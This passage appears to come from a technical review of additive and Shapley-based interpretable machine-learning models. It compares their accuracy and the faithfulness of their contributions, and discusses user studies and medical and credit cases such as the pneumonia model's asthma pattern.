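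The result reverses on the 18 excluded datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues left out 12 of them because both models had a negative $R^2$ in the new region. On two of these 12, both about computer activity, the additive model's $R^2$ was −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was about −5.5 on both. An $R^2$ of −232 corresponds to typical errors of about 15 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 2.5 for LightGBM. Over all 40 datasets, the additive model had the smaller fall on 24, which could easily be chance.

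It's reasonable to exclude datasets on which neither model learned anything useful, but someone deploying a model would care a lot about the difference between 2.5 and 15 standard deviations. The splines probably caused that difference. Boosted trees extend a constant value into regions with no training data, so their predictions stay near the outcomes they were trained on. A spline can rise or fall steeply there, and some of the curves and heat maps that Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted do change sharply where there are no cases.

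The experiment also can't separate the effect of additivity from that of smoothness, since LightGBM has neither property. Testing a boosting machine with pair terms, which is additive but not smooth, would help to separate them. The choice of test regions may also have favoured the splines, because most of the regions were hard for models that rely on nearby cases, as boosted trees do.

These results concern regions missing from the training data, where the relationship between the features and the target stays the same. The experiment didn't test changes in the correlations among features, and such changes can make a strictly additive model very inaccurate.

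### ViaSHAP and the choice of network

Networks with context-dependent contributions can represent interactions, so any loss of accuracy must come from how they are built or trained. Alkhatib and colleagues compared four versions of ViaSHAP with XGBoost, random forests and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on 25 classification datasets. They used default settings for every model and averaged five runs where results depend on random starting values.

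The choice of network mattered much more than the additive output. The version built as a Kolmogorov–Arnold network had the best average rank. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.88 over the 25 datasets, compared with 0.87 for XGBoost, 0.84 for a version with an ordinary network, and 0.82 for a larger ordinary network with as many parameters as the Kolmogorov–Arnold one. On one dataset, Jannis, both ordinary networks averaged 0.57 and varied widely between runs, while the Kolmogorov–Arnold version reached 0.86. Some of the ordinary networks had probably failed to train.

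The small lead over XGBoost comes from a single dataset, PC2, on which ViaSHAP scored 0.827 and XGBoost 0.646. Without PC2, the two averages are equal. Alkhatib and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the Kolmogorov–Arnold version and the tree-based models, but its advantage over the ordinary networks was significant.

They also trained the same Kolmogorov–Arnold network without the Shapley loss, which is the most direct test of how the loss affects performance. The version with the loss was better on 15 datasets, worse on 6 and equal on 4, and they conclude that it significantly outperforms the plain network. The median difference, however, was only 0.001. The two largest gains were on PC2, from 0.458 to 0.827, and on Indian Pines, from 0.935 to 0.985. A score of 0.458 is worse than guessing, so the network seems to have learned nothing useful on PC2 without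 the loss.

Even this result is fragile. ViaSHAP's score on PC2 dropped to 0.659 when Alkhatib and colleagues removed the function that turns its outputs into probabilities. The safest conclusion is that the Shapley loss usually doesn't harm the ranking of cases and occasionally helps as a regulariser.

How ViaSHAP hides features matters more. Switching from the default method to interventional removal lowered the area under the curve by an average of 0.028 over 14 datasets. On one of them, Elevators, it fell from 0.936 to 0.875.

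### ShapPFN and its loss weight

Sena and Azevedo tested ShapPFN, which also uses interventional removal, on 45 classification datasets from OpenML-CC18, a standard collection. Its closest comparison is nanoTabPFN, a small ordinary foundation model with the same main layers, pretrained on the same synthetic tables. The mean areas under the ROC curve were:

| Model | All 45 datasets | Without the 8 used for tuning |
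|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.872 | 0.876 |
| Random forest | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.848 | 0.854 |
| ShapPFN with the Shapley loss | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| ShapPFN without the Shapley loss | 0.837 | 0.842 |

The complete ShapPFN was better than nanoTabPFN on 22 datasets, worse on 21 and equal on 2, so the additive design did not visibly reduce accuracy. Additivity can't explain why ShapPFN trails TabPFN v2, because nanoTabPFN trails it by just as much. TabPFN v2 is a much more powerful model, and the two small models were pretrained only on very small tables.

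The version without the Shapley loss did worse, which is surprising because pushing a network towards strict additivity would be expected to reduce accuracy. The largest gains from the loss came on tables with many columns, such as a dataset of DNA splice junctions with about 60, where the area rose from 0.898 to 0.981. This is possibly because the network has to add up far more contributions than in pretraining, and the loss keeps them in proportion. The masked copies also give the network many more examples per training step. Sena and Azevedo don't report how much results vary between pretraining runs, so part of the average difference of 0.011 may be chance.

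A stronger loss reduced accuracy in the tuning experiments. Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 lowered the area by only 0.003, but raising it to 10 lowered it by 0.031. The contributions agreed with KernelSHAP no better at a weight of 10 than at 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.979 in both cases. The experiments included no weights between 0 and 1, where the best setting could lie.

The comparison with a random forest depends on the amount of training data. On a dataset about electricity prices, the random forest scored 0.843 in Sena and Azevedo's comparison and 0.970 in the one by Alkhatib and colleagues. Sena and Azevedo probably trained on far fewer of the dataset's 45,000 rows. Less data makes the differences between models smaller, because complicated interactions are then hard for any model to learn.

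### Three other designs

In *Neural Additive Experts*, a single setting moves the model from flexible to strictly additive, so the change in error comes from the restriction and not from a change of model type. On the housing data, full additivity raised the error by 29 percent. Raising the penalty weight from the recommended 0.1 to 1 increased the error only from 0.451 to 0.458, but about a third of the variance in each contribution still came from other features.

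Thielmann and colleagues compared NAMformer, which adds a curve for each feature to a transformer, with the same transformer without the curves. They tested both with identical settings on eight datasets and three feature encodings, and concluded that neither was better because most of the differences were within the variation between test runs. After they tuned each model separately, NAMformer was slightly better on six datasets but had about 30 percent more squared error on the other two. These results are for the curves and the joint term together, so they don't show how accurate the curves would be alone, which readers of the plots would need to know.

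TICL³ uses the foundation model TabICLv2 to build a linear rule for each case. Eisenberg and colleagues report that it was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2 over 386 evaluations on classification datasets and beat CatBoost in 266 (69 percent). TICL³ fits its rules to TabICLv2's own predictions, so the 1.1 points are roughly the loss from replacing those predictions with a linear formula for each case. The win over CatBoost is less informative about additivity because the training sets were small, which suits tabular foundation models.

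### Images

Strict additivity reduces accuracy far more when the features are parts of an image. In Enouen and Liu's experiment with bird photographs, the additive model was 32 percentage points less accurate than the unrestricted network. A column such as age has the same meaning in every row, but a patch of brown feathers can belong to many species and appear in different places in different photographs. The drop in accuracy was similar for an additive text model, at about 30 points.

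Context-dependent contributions avoid this restriction, but their effect on accuracy with images is unknown. Alkhatib and colleagues trained three image versions of ViaSHAP on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and report areas under the curve from 0.960 to 0.983. They don't give results for the same networks trained without the Shapley loss. The area under the curve is also a lenient measure for such an easy dataset, so a substantial loss of accuracy might barely lower it.

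### What a small gap means

When a strictly additive model is almost as accurate as an unrestricted one, single-feature effects are nearly enough to predict the outcome for cases like those in the test data. The plotted curves also describe the additive model completely. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the true relationship has no interactions. The curves can imitate an interaction when features are correlated, and the unrestricted model may have failed to learn real interactions if there were few training cases.

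A network with context-dependent contributions can be just as accurate when the data are full of interactions, because each feature's contribution can depend on other features. On the housing data, neural additive experts came within 0.008 of XGBoost's error, but they needed interactions to do so. Their error was 29 percent higher under full additivity. Plots of the contributions against single features therefore don't describe the whole model.

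Accuracy is also a very poor guide to whether such a network divides its score sensibly among the features. The two versions of ShapPFN differed by only 0.011 in mean area under the curve, but only one produced contributions that closely matched KernelSHAP's Shapley values.

Training a strictly additive model on the same data would show how much of a context-dependent network's accuracy relies on interactions. The main comparisons for ViaSHAP and ShapPFN don't include such a model, so it's unclear on which of their datasets it would have been as accurate.

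## Tests on trained networks: do the contributions describe the model?

Researchers test whether an additive network's contributions describe its behaviour by running the trained network again on altered inputs. Some compare the contributions with Shapley values computed from many masked copies of each row, while others remove the features with the largest contributions and measure how much the prediction changes.

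### ShapPFN with and without its Shapley loss

Sena and Azevedo compared ShapPFN's contributions with KernelSHAP's values on 14 classification datasets with 4 to 10 features. KernelSHAP explained 50 test rows per dataset, using a background sample of 150 rows. Ten features form only 1,024 sets, few enough to try them all, so its values were probably close to exact for that background. The mean agreement over the 14 datasets was:

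| Measure of agreement | With the Shapley loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.963 | 0.179 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.987 | 0.750 |
| Rank correlation | 0.954 | 0.687 |

$R^2$ is the strictest of these measures because it penalises contributions of the wrong size. Rank correlation depends only on their order, and cosine similarity is unaffected by their overall scale. Without the loss, the contributions therefore pointed roughly in the right direction but had the wrong sizes. On three datasets $R^2$ was negative, so using the average value for every contribution would have been more accurate.

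Both versions have the same architecture, so additivity alone doesn't produce Shapley values. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the lowest $R^2$ with the loss (0.919) was well above the highest without it (0.679). Eight of the 14 datasets were also used for tuning, but the mean $R^2$ on the other six was slightly higher, at 0.97.

KernelSHAP took an average of 610 seconds per dataset, against 0.06 for ShapPFN, but two datasets account for three quarters of KernelSHAP's total time. Its median was about 114 seconds. Sena and Azevedo report a typical speedup of 1,364 times, calculated as a geometric mean.

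KernelSHAP was too slow to run on tables with more than ten features, so the agreement is unknown for 31 of the 45 benchmark datasets. A fast explanation would also save the most time on these datasets.

### ViaSHAP on wider tables

Alkhatib and colleagues tested wider tables. For every test row in 25 datasets, they ran an unbiased version of KernelSHAP until its estimates converged. With default settings, the cosine similarity between these estimates and the contributions from the Kolmogorov–Arnold version of ViaSHAP averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.47 to 0.97. The second-lowest similarity, 0.53, was on PC2, the dataset that accounts for ViaSHAP's small lead over XGBoost in accuracy.

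Removing the link function helped most. It raised the average cosine similarity to 0.95, with an average $R^2$ of 0.87. A mismatch of scales may have caused the earlier errors, because contributions that add up to a score can't also be the Shapley values of the probability computed from it. Increasing the weight on the Shapley loss also improved agreement, until the weight was so large that the network stopped learning. The number of masked copies per row made little difference.

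Even without the link function, $R^2$ was only 0.33 on Indian Pines, which has over 200 features, and 0.43 on a theorem-proving dataset with about 50 features. ShapPFN's results on narrow tables may therefore not hold for wide ones.

The contributions were much less accurate when Alkhatib and colleagues trained ViaSHAP with interventional removal and checked it against KernelSHAP with the same kind of removal. On the 14 datasets they tried, cosine similarity averaged 0.49, compared with 0.95 for the default method, and $R^2$ was negative on 11 of them.

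ViaSHAP's lack of a baseline term may be part of the problem. Its contributions add up to a row's whole score, whereas KernelSHAP's values add up to the difference between that score and the average score, so the totals differ unless the average score is zero. On the Abalone dataset, the cosine similarity was only 0.10 but the rank correlation was 0.70, a pattern that would arise if every contribution were off by a similar amount. This can't explain the results on Helena or Indian Pines, where the rank correlation was about zero as well. ShapPFN uses interventional removal, has a baseline term and agrees closely with KernelSHAP, so interventional removal doesn't in itself prevent close agreement.

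### What agreement with KernelSHAP establishes

When agreement is close, a user can read off the network's Shapley values without the slow calculation, but these are the values for only one way of removing features.

Suppose a feature has mean 0, variance 1 and shape function $x^2$. At a value of 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the score. ViaSHAP's default method replaces the feature with its mean, which lowers the score by 0.25, so the contribution is +0.25. Interventional removal averages $x^2$ over the data, which gives 1, so the contribution is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The two methods give opposite signs for the same model and case. ViaSHAP's $R^2$ of 0.87 and ShapPFN's 0.96 therefore measure agreement with different targets, and neither score can be used to decide which kind of removal suits a user's question.

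The comparison also can't show whether a network behaves differently on masked rows, and it favours networks that have learned weaker interactions. Neither group measured how much of the data's interactions its network had kept.

### An additive head for text decisions

Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tried to build exact word contributions into Laya, an open-weight model that chooses among options described in words. For example, it might choose between setting a calendar event and converting a time in response to a voice assistant request. Laya's encoder turns each token (a word, part of a word or a special marker) into a vector. The head, the final part of the network, uses these vectors to score the options.

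Brom and Li replaced the head with a sum. Token $t$ contributes

$$e_{t,j}=\mathrm{LN}(h_t)^\top U V^\top\,\mathrm{LN}(\tilde m_j)$$

to the score of option $j$. Here $h_t$ is the token's vector, $\tilde m_j$ is the option's vector computed with no request present, and LN rescales each vector to a standard size. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ project both vectors into 64 dimensions, where the contribution is large if they match. An option's score is a bias plus the contributions of all the tokens.

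Over three training runs, the original head was 96 to 97 percent accurate. The additive head was 61 to 75 percent accurate in Portuguese and 59 to 71 percent in English, on average 28.7 and 31.8 percentage points lower than the original. In the one run with a reported training accuracy, the additive head was only 69 percent accurate on its training data, so it was underfitting.

The contributions didn't explain the additive model either. Brom and Li split each request into at most eight words or short spans and ran the model on every combination of them, which gives exact Shapley values for deleting words. On 770 Portuguese requests, the average rank correlation between the word contributions and these values was 0.024. Randomly shuffling the contributions gives a correlation above 0.035 one time in a hundred, so the result is indistinguishable from chance. In the median request, 69 percent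 of the total evidence was on tokens that aren't words, such as the marker at the end of the text.

The encoder has already mixed the words by the time the head adds up the contributions. Each vector $h_t$ can contain information about the whole request, so the sum runs over positions, not over the words at those positions. Suppose the request is "cancel my alarm" and the contributions to the correct option are 0.1 for "cancel", 0 for "my", 0.2 for "alarm" and 3.5 for the closing marker. Deleting "cancel" changes the vector at the closing marker, which might now contribute only 0.5. The score would then fall from 3.8 to 0.7, although "cancel" contributed just 0.1.

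ShapPFN's layers also mix information between features before the final sum, and its contributions were poor without the Shapley loss. Brom and Li trained the additive head with the same recipe as the original, so no part of the training pushed its contributions towards Shapley values. It is still unknown whether a Shapley loss would have fixed them.

### Why attention doesn't produce sums by itself

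Brom and Li imposed the additive form because, as Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues argued in *Attention mechanisms don't learn additive models* (2024), a transformer's attention layers do not learn it on their own. A simple case shows the difficulty. An attention layer outputs

$$\sum_t \alpha_t v_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}},$$

where $v_t$ is the value of token $t$ and $s_t$ determines its weight. The weights always add up to 1, so the output is an average, and every extra token takes weight from the others.

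Suppose a layer averages the values of the words with equal weights, and "good" has the value 1 while all other words have the value 0. The output is 1 for "good", 1/2 for "good film" and 1/3 for "good long film". In an additive model, "good" would add the same amount each time and the neutral words would change nothing. Further layers can partly compensate for the averaging, but they also mix the words more.

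### Adding a penalised residual

As a fallback, Brom and Li added a second term from the original head to each option's score and penalised the square of that term. They measured how much of the variation in scores between options came from the additive sum. With a penalty weight of 0.01, almost none of it did, and accuracy was about 97 percent. At 0.1, the sum's share was 62 percent, and accuracy was still 96 to 97 percent. At 1, the share was over 99.5 percent, and the model was less accurate than the original by 3.7 points in Portuguese and 3.8 points in English.

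With the strongest penalty, the extra term supplies less than half a percent of the variation, so the sum must determine most of the predictions. Yet this model is about 25 points more accurate than the purely additive one. The purely additive model's loss of about 30 points therefore looks more like a failure of training than a limit on what such a sum can represent. Enouen and Liu's additive text model also lost about 30 points, but the explanation is probably different, because a strictly additive model can't combine words at all.

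The contributions improved less than the accuracy. Their rank correlation with the model's exact Shapley values rose to 0.226, clearly better than chance but still low, and 58 percent of the evidence remained outside the words. A high additive share means only that the sum determines the score. The probabilities were also less reliable than the original head's, with a calibration error of 0.06 to 0.09 compared with 0.01 to 0.02.

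Explaining the original head afterwards worked much better. Deleting one word at a time gave a rank correlation of 0.567 with the head's exact Shapley values, and SLALOM, an approximate model that Leemann and colleagues designed for transformers, reached 0.840. Short requests don't need the approximation, because computing the exact values took a median of only 64 runs of the model, though the number of runs doubles with every additional word or span. Here, the post-hoc explanation is more faithful than the built-in one and doesn't reduce accuracy.

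### Removing the most important features

A deletion test ranks features by their contributions, removes the highest-ranked ones and measures how much the prediction changes. It needs no Shapley values as a reference, but the tester still has to choose what to put in place of a removed feature.

Alkhatib and colleagues used such a test for ViaSHAP's image versions, where exact Shapley values would take too much computation. They compared ViaSHAP's contributions with those of FastSHAP, which they trained to explain the same networks. For the largest network, removing the parts of the image that ViaSHAP ranked highest reduced the accuracy score to 0.554, compared with 0.778 for FastSHAP's ranking. Keeping only the highest-ranked parts gave 0.997 for ViaSHAP and 0.978 for FastSHAP. ViaSHAP's ranking was also better for the other two networks. Part of this advantage may come from ViaSHAP's training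 on masked images like those in the test.

Shapley values don't always give the best ranking for a deletion test. Brom and Li checked every possible order of deleting words from each request. The order given by the exact Shapley values lowered the original head's score faster than about 92 percent of the others on average. Deleting one word at a time can fail completely when a text is redundant. For a Portuguese request to be notified about calendar events, the model gave its answer a probability of 0.9999, and no single deletion changed that answer.

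### Deletion tests on hypergraphs

In *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested HGNAN, a neural additive model for hypergraphs (networks whose links can join any number of nodes). HGNAN applies a shape function to each feature of each node, then sums the results over a node and its neighbours, weighting some neighbours more than others.

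On a dataset of 3D objects, replacing the top 20 percent of features in HGNAN's own ranking with their averages lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.50. The drop was 0.36 with a ranking by gradient times input, a standard post-hoc method, and 0.07 with a random choice. Keeping only the top 20 percent lowered the probability by 0.23, 0.39 and 0.77 respectively, so HGNAN's ranking was the best on both tests.

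The results were mixed when the task was to find missing reactions in four metabolic networks. The table shows how many points the area under the ROC curve fell when Feng and colleagues set the top 20 percent of a reaction's features to zero:

| Ranking used | iAF1260b | iSB619 | iJR904 | iYO844 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGNAN's contributions | 30.4 | 16.9 | 29.5 | 26.8 |
| Gradient times input | 25.3 | 5.4 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
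| Random choice | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

A post-hoc method can do better on this test than the contributions the model actually adds up, even when those contributions are exact. The area under the curve depends only on how the model ranks the reactions, so a feature that adds the same large amount to every reaction has a large contribution but no effect on the ranking. Setting a feature to zero also changes the score by the difference between two points on the feature's curve, which can be small even if the contribution is large.

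HGNAN also assigns contributions to neighbouring reactions. On iAF1260b and iSB619, removing the ten largest of these contributions had 66 and 81 percent of the effect of removing all of them, while removing ten at random had almost no effect. Feng and colleagues emphasise these two networks. On the other two, removing the ten largest had only about 17 percent of the full effect, so a short list of neighbours would leave out most of the neighbours' influence on the prediction.

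Ratios can also make a small effect look large. On the 3D objects, removing the neighbour with the highest weight had 12 times the effect of removing a random one, but it lowered the probability by only 0.005.

### Deletion tests on TICL³

TICL³ builds a separate linear rule for each case. Eisenberg and colleagues tested its contributions on ten datasets, using 50 cases from each. They replaced features with their averages one at a time, starting with the feature that most supported the predicted class. They measured the rank correlation between the number of features replaced and the total fall in that class's probability. The correlation was 0.470 for TICL³'s own contributions, 0.384 for KernelSHAP applied to the same model, and 0.534 for REAL-X, which trains a separate network to select features.

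This measure captures how steadily the probability falls but not how far. Exact contributions can also score badly on it. Suppose the exact contributions under a fixed linear rule are +3, +2, +1, −1 and −2. Replacing the features in that order lowers the score by a running total of 3, 5, 6, 5 and 3, because replacing a feature with a negative contribution raises the score again. If the test continues through all five features, the rank correlation is zero.

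A further complication for TICL³ is that the contributions describe the rule for the original case, while the deletion test measures the whole procedure, including the choice of neighbours. The version with one linear rule for the whole table is much less accurate but doesn't have this problem. In Eisenberg and colleagues' ablations, it scored 0.610, compared with 0.530 for the full method.

TICL³'s coefficients were also tested on four artificial tasks where the features that determined each label were known. The selected features were scored by F1, which is 1 when a method finds all the right features and no others. TICL³ averaged 0.54, the best of the four interpretable models compared. LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, averaged 0.71 when applied to the foundation model behind TICL³. The built-in contributions were therefore less useful for finding the relevant features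 than a post-hoc explanation of the foundation model, even though TICL³ adds up those contributions to make its prediction.

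## Studies of users and cases from practice

Exact contributions help only if people draw the right conclusions from them. Researchers have tested whether data scientists, lay people and doctors do so with additive or linear models. Published cases from medicine and lending describe what experts have done with the curves.

### Data scientists looking for errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. The model's predictions then spiked at 38. Six participants saw the curves of an explainable boosting machine, and five saw SHAP values for LightGBM.

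Four of the planted problems were in the data itself, and participants caught them in only 11 of 44 chances. Only four people questioned the spike at 38. One participant who used the additive model wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and randomly assigned each to one of the two tools. About half saw scrambled explanations that presented the least important features as the most important. People who used the additive model answered more questions about the plots correctly and reported less mental effort than SHAP users. When the explanations were scrambled, they also had less confidence in the model than SHAP users did.

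Even so, the groups did not differ significantly in how ready they thought the model was for deployment, and about two thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it. Across both tools, only 1.9 percent of participants accurately described the score axis on the plots for single features, and nearly half misunderstood it completely.

The survey results favour additive models, but they can't show that exactness was the reason. The two tools explained different models and drew different plots, and a curve may be easier to read than a cloud of points. If so, ViaSHAP would not share the advantage, because its contributions also form a cloud when plotted against a single feature. Three of the researchers had also helped build the additive tool.

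### A visible formula and an unusual apartment

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear regression that used either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula.

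People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model would have helped, since it was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms therefore added $700,000, and the prediction was far too high. The four experiments compared how much people corrected it:

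| Experiment | People | Set-up | Correction by people who saw the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to US levels | Smaller |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first gave their own estimate | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No message about the apartment | Smaller |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Message that the apartment was unusual | No clear difference |

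Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms removed the difference. In the third experiment, people had to look at each apartment before they saw the model, which may have had the same effect.

The model's mistake was a missing interaction, since the value of a third bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms. Every strictly additive model has this limitation, and anyone who looks for it can see it in the formula. The researchers used the formula to find apartments that the model would overprice, but it didn't help participants who were pricing one apartment after another. The participants were lay people reading a short list of coefficients, so specialists reading curves might do better or worse.

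### Doctors reading curves

*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested twelve doctors at a German university hospital. After a ten-minute video, the doctors reviewed four curves and four heat maps from a model that predicts death among intensive-care patients. Half of these plots contradicted medical knowledge.

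The doctors judged 83 percent of yes-or-no statements about the plots correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent, so their score is equivalent to knowing about two thirds of the answers and guessing the rest. Heat maps were about as easy for them as curves. Their median rating of their own understanding was "certain", which seems a little too confident.

The doctors hardly agreed on which plots should stay in the model, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute this to different standards. Some doctors kept most of the plots and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others kept only what matched their medical knowledge. Reporting that a doctor approved a model's curves is therefore of little use unless the report also gives the standard the doctor applied.

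Making the model small enough to review also reduced its accuracy. The area under the ROC curve was 0.872 with all 714 features and 0.850 in the version for the doctors, which had 34 features and 34 pair terms. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive when deaths are rare, fell from 0.533 to 0.456. Even in the small model, a reader would have to combine four curves to see the effect of a deeper coma, because the model included both the total score on a coma scale and the three scores that make up the total.

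### Are the curves too irregular to read?

One of the doctors' most frequent complaints was that risks fluctuated with small changes in a feature. Koike also objects to such irregular curves because practitioners can't check them against what experts know, so BAM allows only curves with a single peak or valley.

Koike's Titanic example has a hill for women in first class, a valley for older passengers in third class, and a smaller hill for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. Koike notes that the first two fit historical accounts of who survived. Five of the doctors praised linear relationships, and their comments suggest that people would find such shapes easier to understand. But Koike compared the shapes with history himself and did not test them on other readers. Someone who wants to know the effect of passenger class also has to combine two maps, because class appears in both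 the first hill and the valley.

Simple shapes can also hide faults from anyone checking the data. A fault in the data caused the spike at age 38 in Kaur and colleagues' model. A single broad hill would have hidden the spike, but the fault could still have distorted the predictions. It may be better to review a model with its irregular curves and then simplify them for other audiences. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, observed data scientists doing something similar with an interactive viewer, tailoring explanations to their audience and weighing simplicity against completeness.

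A smooth curve doesn't help much if the feature is hard to interpret. Condor and Pardos (2024), in *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models*, graded pupils' short answers about sound waves using 62 features. Each feature is a language model's measure of how closely any part of an answer resembles a word or phrase from the marking guide, such as "water is more dense". The additive network shows exactly how much each similarity adds to the grade, but not why the language model rated two phrases as similar. A teacher could therefore follow the sum and still not know whether the pupil had expressed the idea.

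### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. In the mid-1990s, a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that learned readable rules had linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

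The pattern was real, because patients with asthma who developed pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. Using the pattern to decide whom to admit would have meant sending such patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, such as removing the feature and retraining, but they worried that the networks had probably learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment.

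Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pair terms on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. Its area under the curve was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The model's plot again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. This time, an expert could easily correct this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk.

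The data can't determine how the new curve should look. Suppose the asthma term is −0.5 in log-odds, and a patient's other contributions give an 11 percent risk of death. The original model predicts 7 percent for this patient. Deleting the term raises the prediction to 11 percent, and changing it to +0.5 raises it to 17 percent. Test accuracy can't show which edit is right, because patients with asthma in the test data received the same intensive care, so the unedited model would probably score best. The expert has to use evidence from outside the dataset to estimate what would happen to these patients without that care.

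Editing also requires the effect to have a fixed place in the model. In a model with pair terms, the expert has to check every heat map that includes asthma. ViaSHAP and ShapPFN have no curve to redraw, because their contributions depend on context. A plot might reveal the problem, but correcting it would probably mean changing the data or the training.

The asthma contribution was exactly the number the model added, and it correctly described how often patients with asthma died under existing care. It was wrong only as a prediction of what would happen if their care changed. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that people with asthma have a lower risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". An insurer that only needs to predict deaths under current care could therefore use the model without correcting it.

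### Short lists of contributions

Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many to inspect, so they showed the six largest contributions for individual patients. One patient had a predicted probability of return of 93 percent, compared with an average of about 9 percent. The four largest contributions came from the patient's number of hospital stays in total, in the past year, in the past six months and in the past three months.

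These features overlap, and a stay last month counts in all four. The model could have divided the effect among them in many other ways and made similar predictions. The six listed contributions are exact, but they add up to only 1.49 in log-odds. Going from 9 to 93 percent takes about 4.95, so roughly 70 percent of the increase comes from terms that a doctor reading the list would not see.

### Explaining a surprising curve

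Agarwal and colleagues worked with doctors to review the curves of a neural additive model that predicts deaths in intensive care. One curve showed that patients with AIDS had a lower risk of dying, which looks as suspicious as the asthma pattern. The doctors thought it was probably correct, because AIDS is one of the more treatable reasons for being in intensive care. Patients admitted for AIDS are often there for that reason rather than for a more dangerous condition.

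Despite these verdicts, the two cases are alike in that a serious disease lowers the predicted risk because of how patients reached the hospital or what happened to them there. The AIDS curve is acceptable for predicting deaths among patients already in intensive care, but it would be as dangerous as the asthma rule if a hospital used it to decide whom to admit.

The predicted risk falls when bilirubin, a substance that builds up in liver disease, rises above 50. Agarwal and colleagues believe that these patients begin dialysis and other effective treatment. This is plausible, but the model had no information about treatment, and they don't report checking whether the patients received it. They had no explanation for another drop near 35 and left it for further study.

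People can think of a reason for almost any curve's shape. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, one participant gave reasons why a scrambled explanation made "actual sense". A review of curves by doctors would be more convincing if some of the curves had been secretly reversed and the doctors had rejected those.

### Credit scores and reasons for refusal

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a model on credit reports to predict applicants' FICO scores, which many US lenders use. For one high-scoring applicant, the largest contributions came from having accounts open for 235 months on average and using none of the available revolving credit. For a low-scoring applicant, they came from having 57 credit accounts and still owing 68 percent of the original amount on instalment loans.

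Even this simple example is easy to misread. The first applicant gained from using no revolving credit, but the curve rises at first, so using a little would have raised the score further. The second applicant had 44 satisfactory accounts and 11 that had been at least 60 days overdue. The total number of accounts is closely related to the number of satisfactory ones, so another contribution could offset part of the penalty for having many accounts. The contributions explain how the additive model estimates the FICO score, not how the proprietary formula calculates it.

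Such lists have a legal use in the US, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give people they refuse the specific main reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for the reasons. Official commentary on the regulation that implements the Act has long accepted two ways of finding the reasons in a credit score. A lender can look for the features on which the applicant did worst compared with either the average applicant or people who only just passed.

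A strictly additive model makes both calculations easy. If its curves average zero over all applicants, the first method just picks the most unfavourable contributions. In the loan example, with +1.2 for a short credit history and +0.7 for debts, credit history is the main reason. But if people who only just passed averaged +0.9 for credit history and −0.2 for debts, the applicant is worse than them by 0.3 on credit history and by 0.9 on debts. The letter would then give debts as the main reason, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

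The training data may not provide either average. A lender usually learns whether a loan was repaid only for people it accepted, so it has to re-centre curves centred on those people before using them to give reasons. If the model includes interactions, the lender also has to choose how to divide a shared effect between features. When features are correlated, another equally accurate model might produce different reasons for the same applicant.

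### What published successes leave out

The pneumonia case became famous because someone noticed the problem. Researchers who wrongly accept a curve would often never find out, and those who do have little reason to publish the case. The published cases therefore can't show how often experts miss such errors.

They also favour errors that contradict what experts already believe. Nearly everyone knows that asthma is bad for the lungs, so a lower risk for asthma patients stands out. If intensive treatment had made a dangerous disease look only slightly dangerous, the curve would still have shown a higher risk, as expected, and reviewers would probably have missed the error.

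The pneumonia project's researchers had readable models in the 1990s and caught the asthma pattern, but Caruana and colleagues write that the project did not recognise two similar ones. The later additive model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more intensive care.
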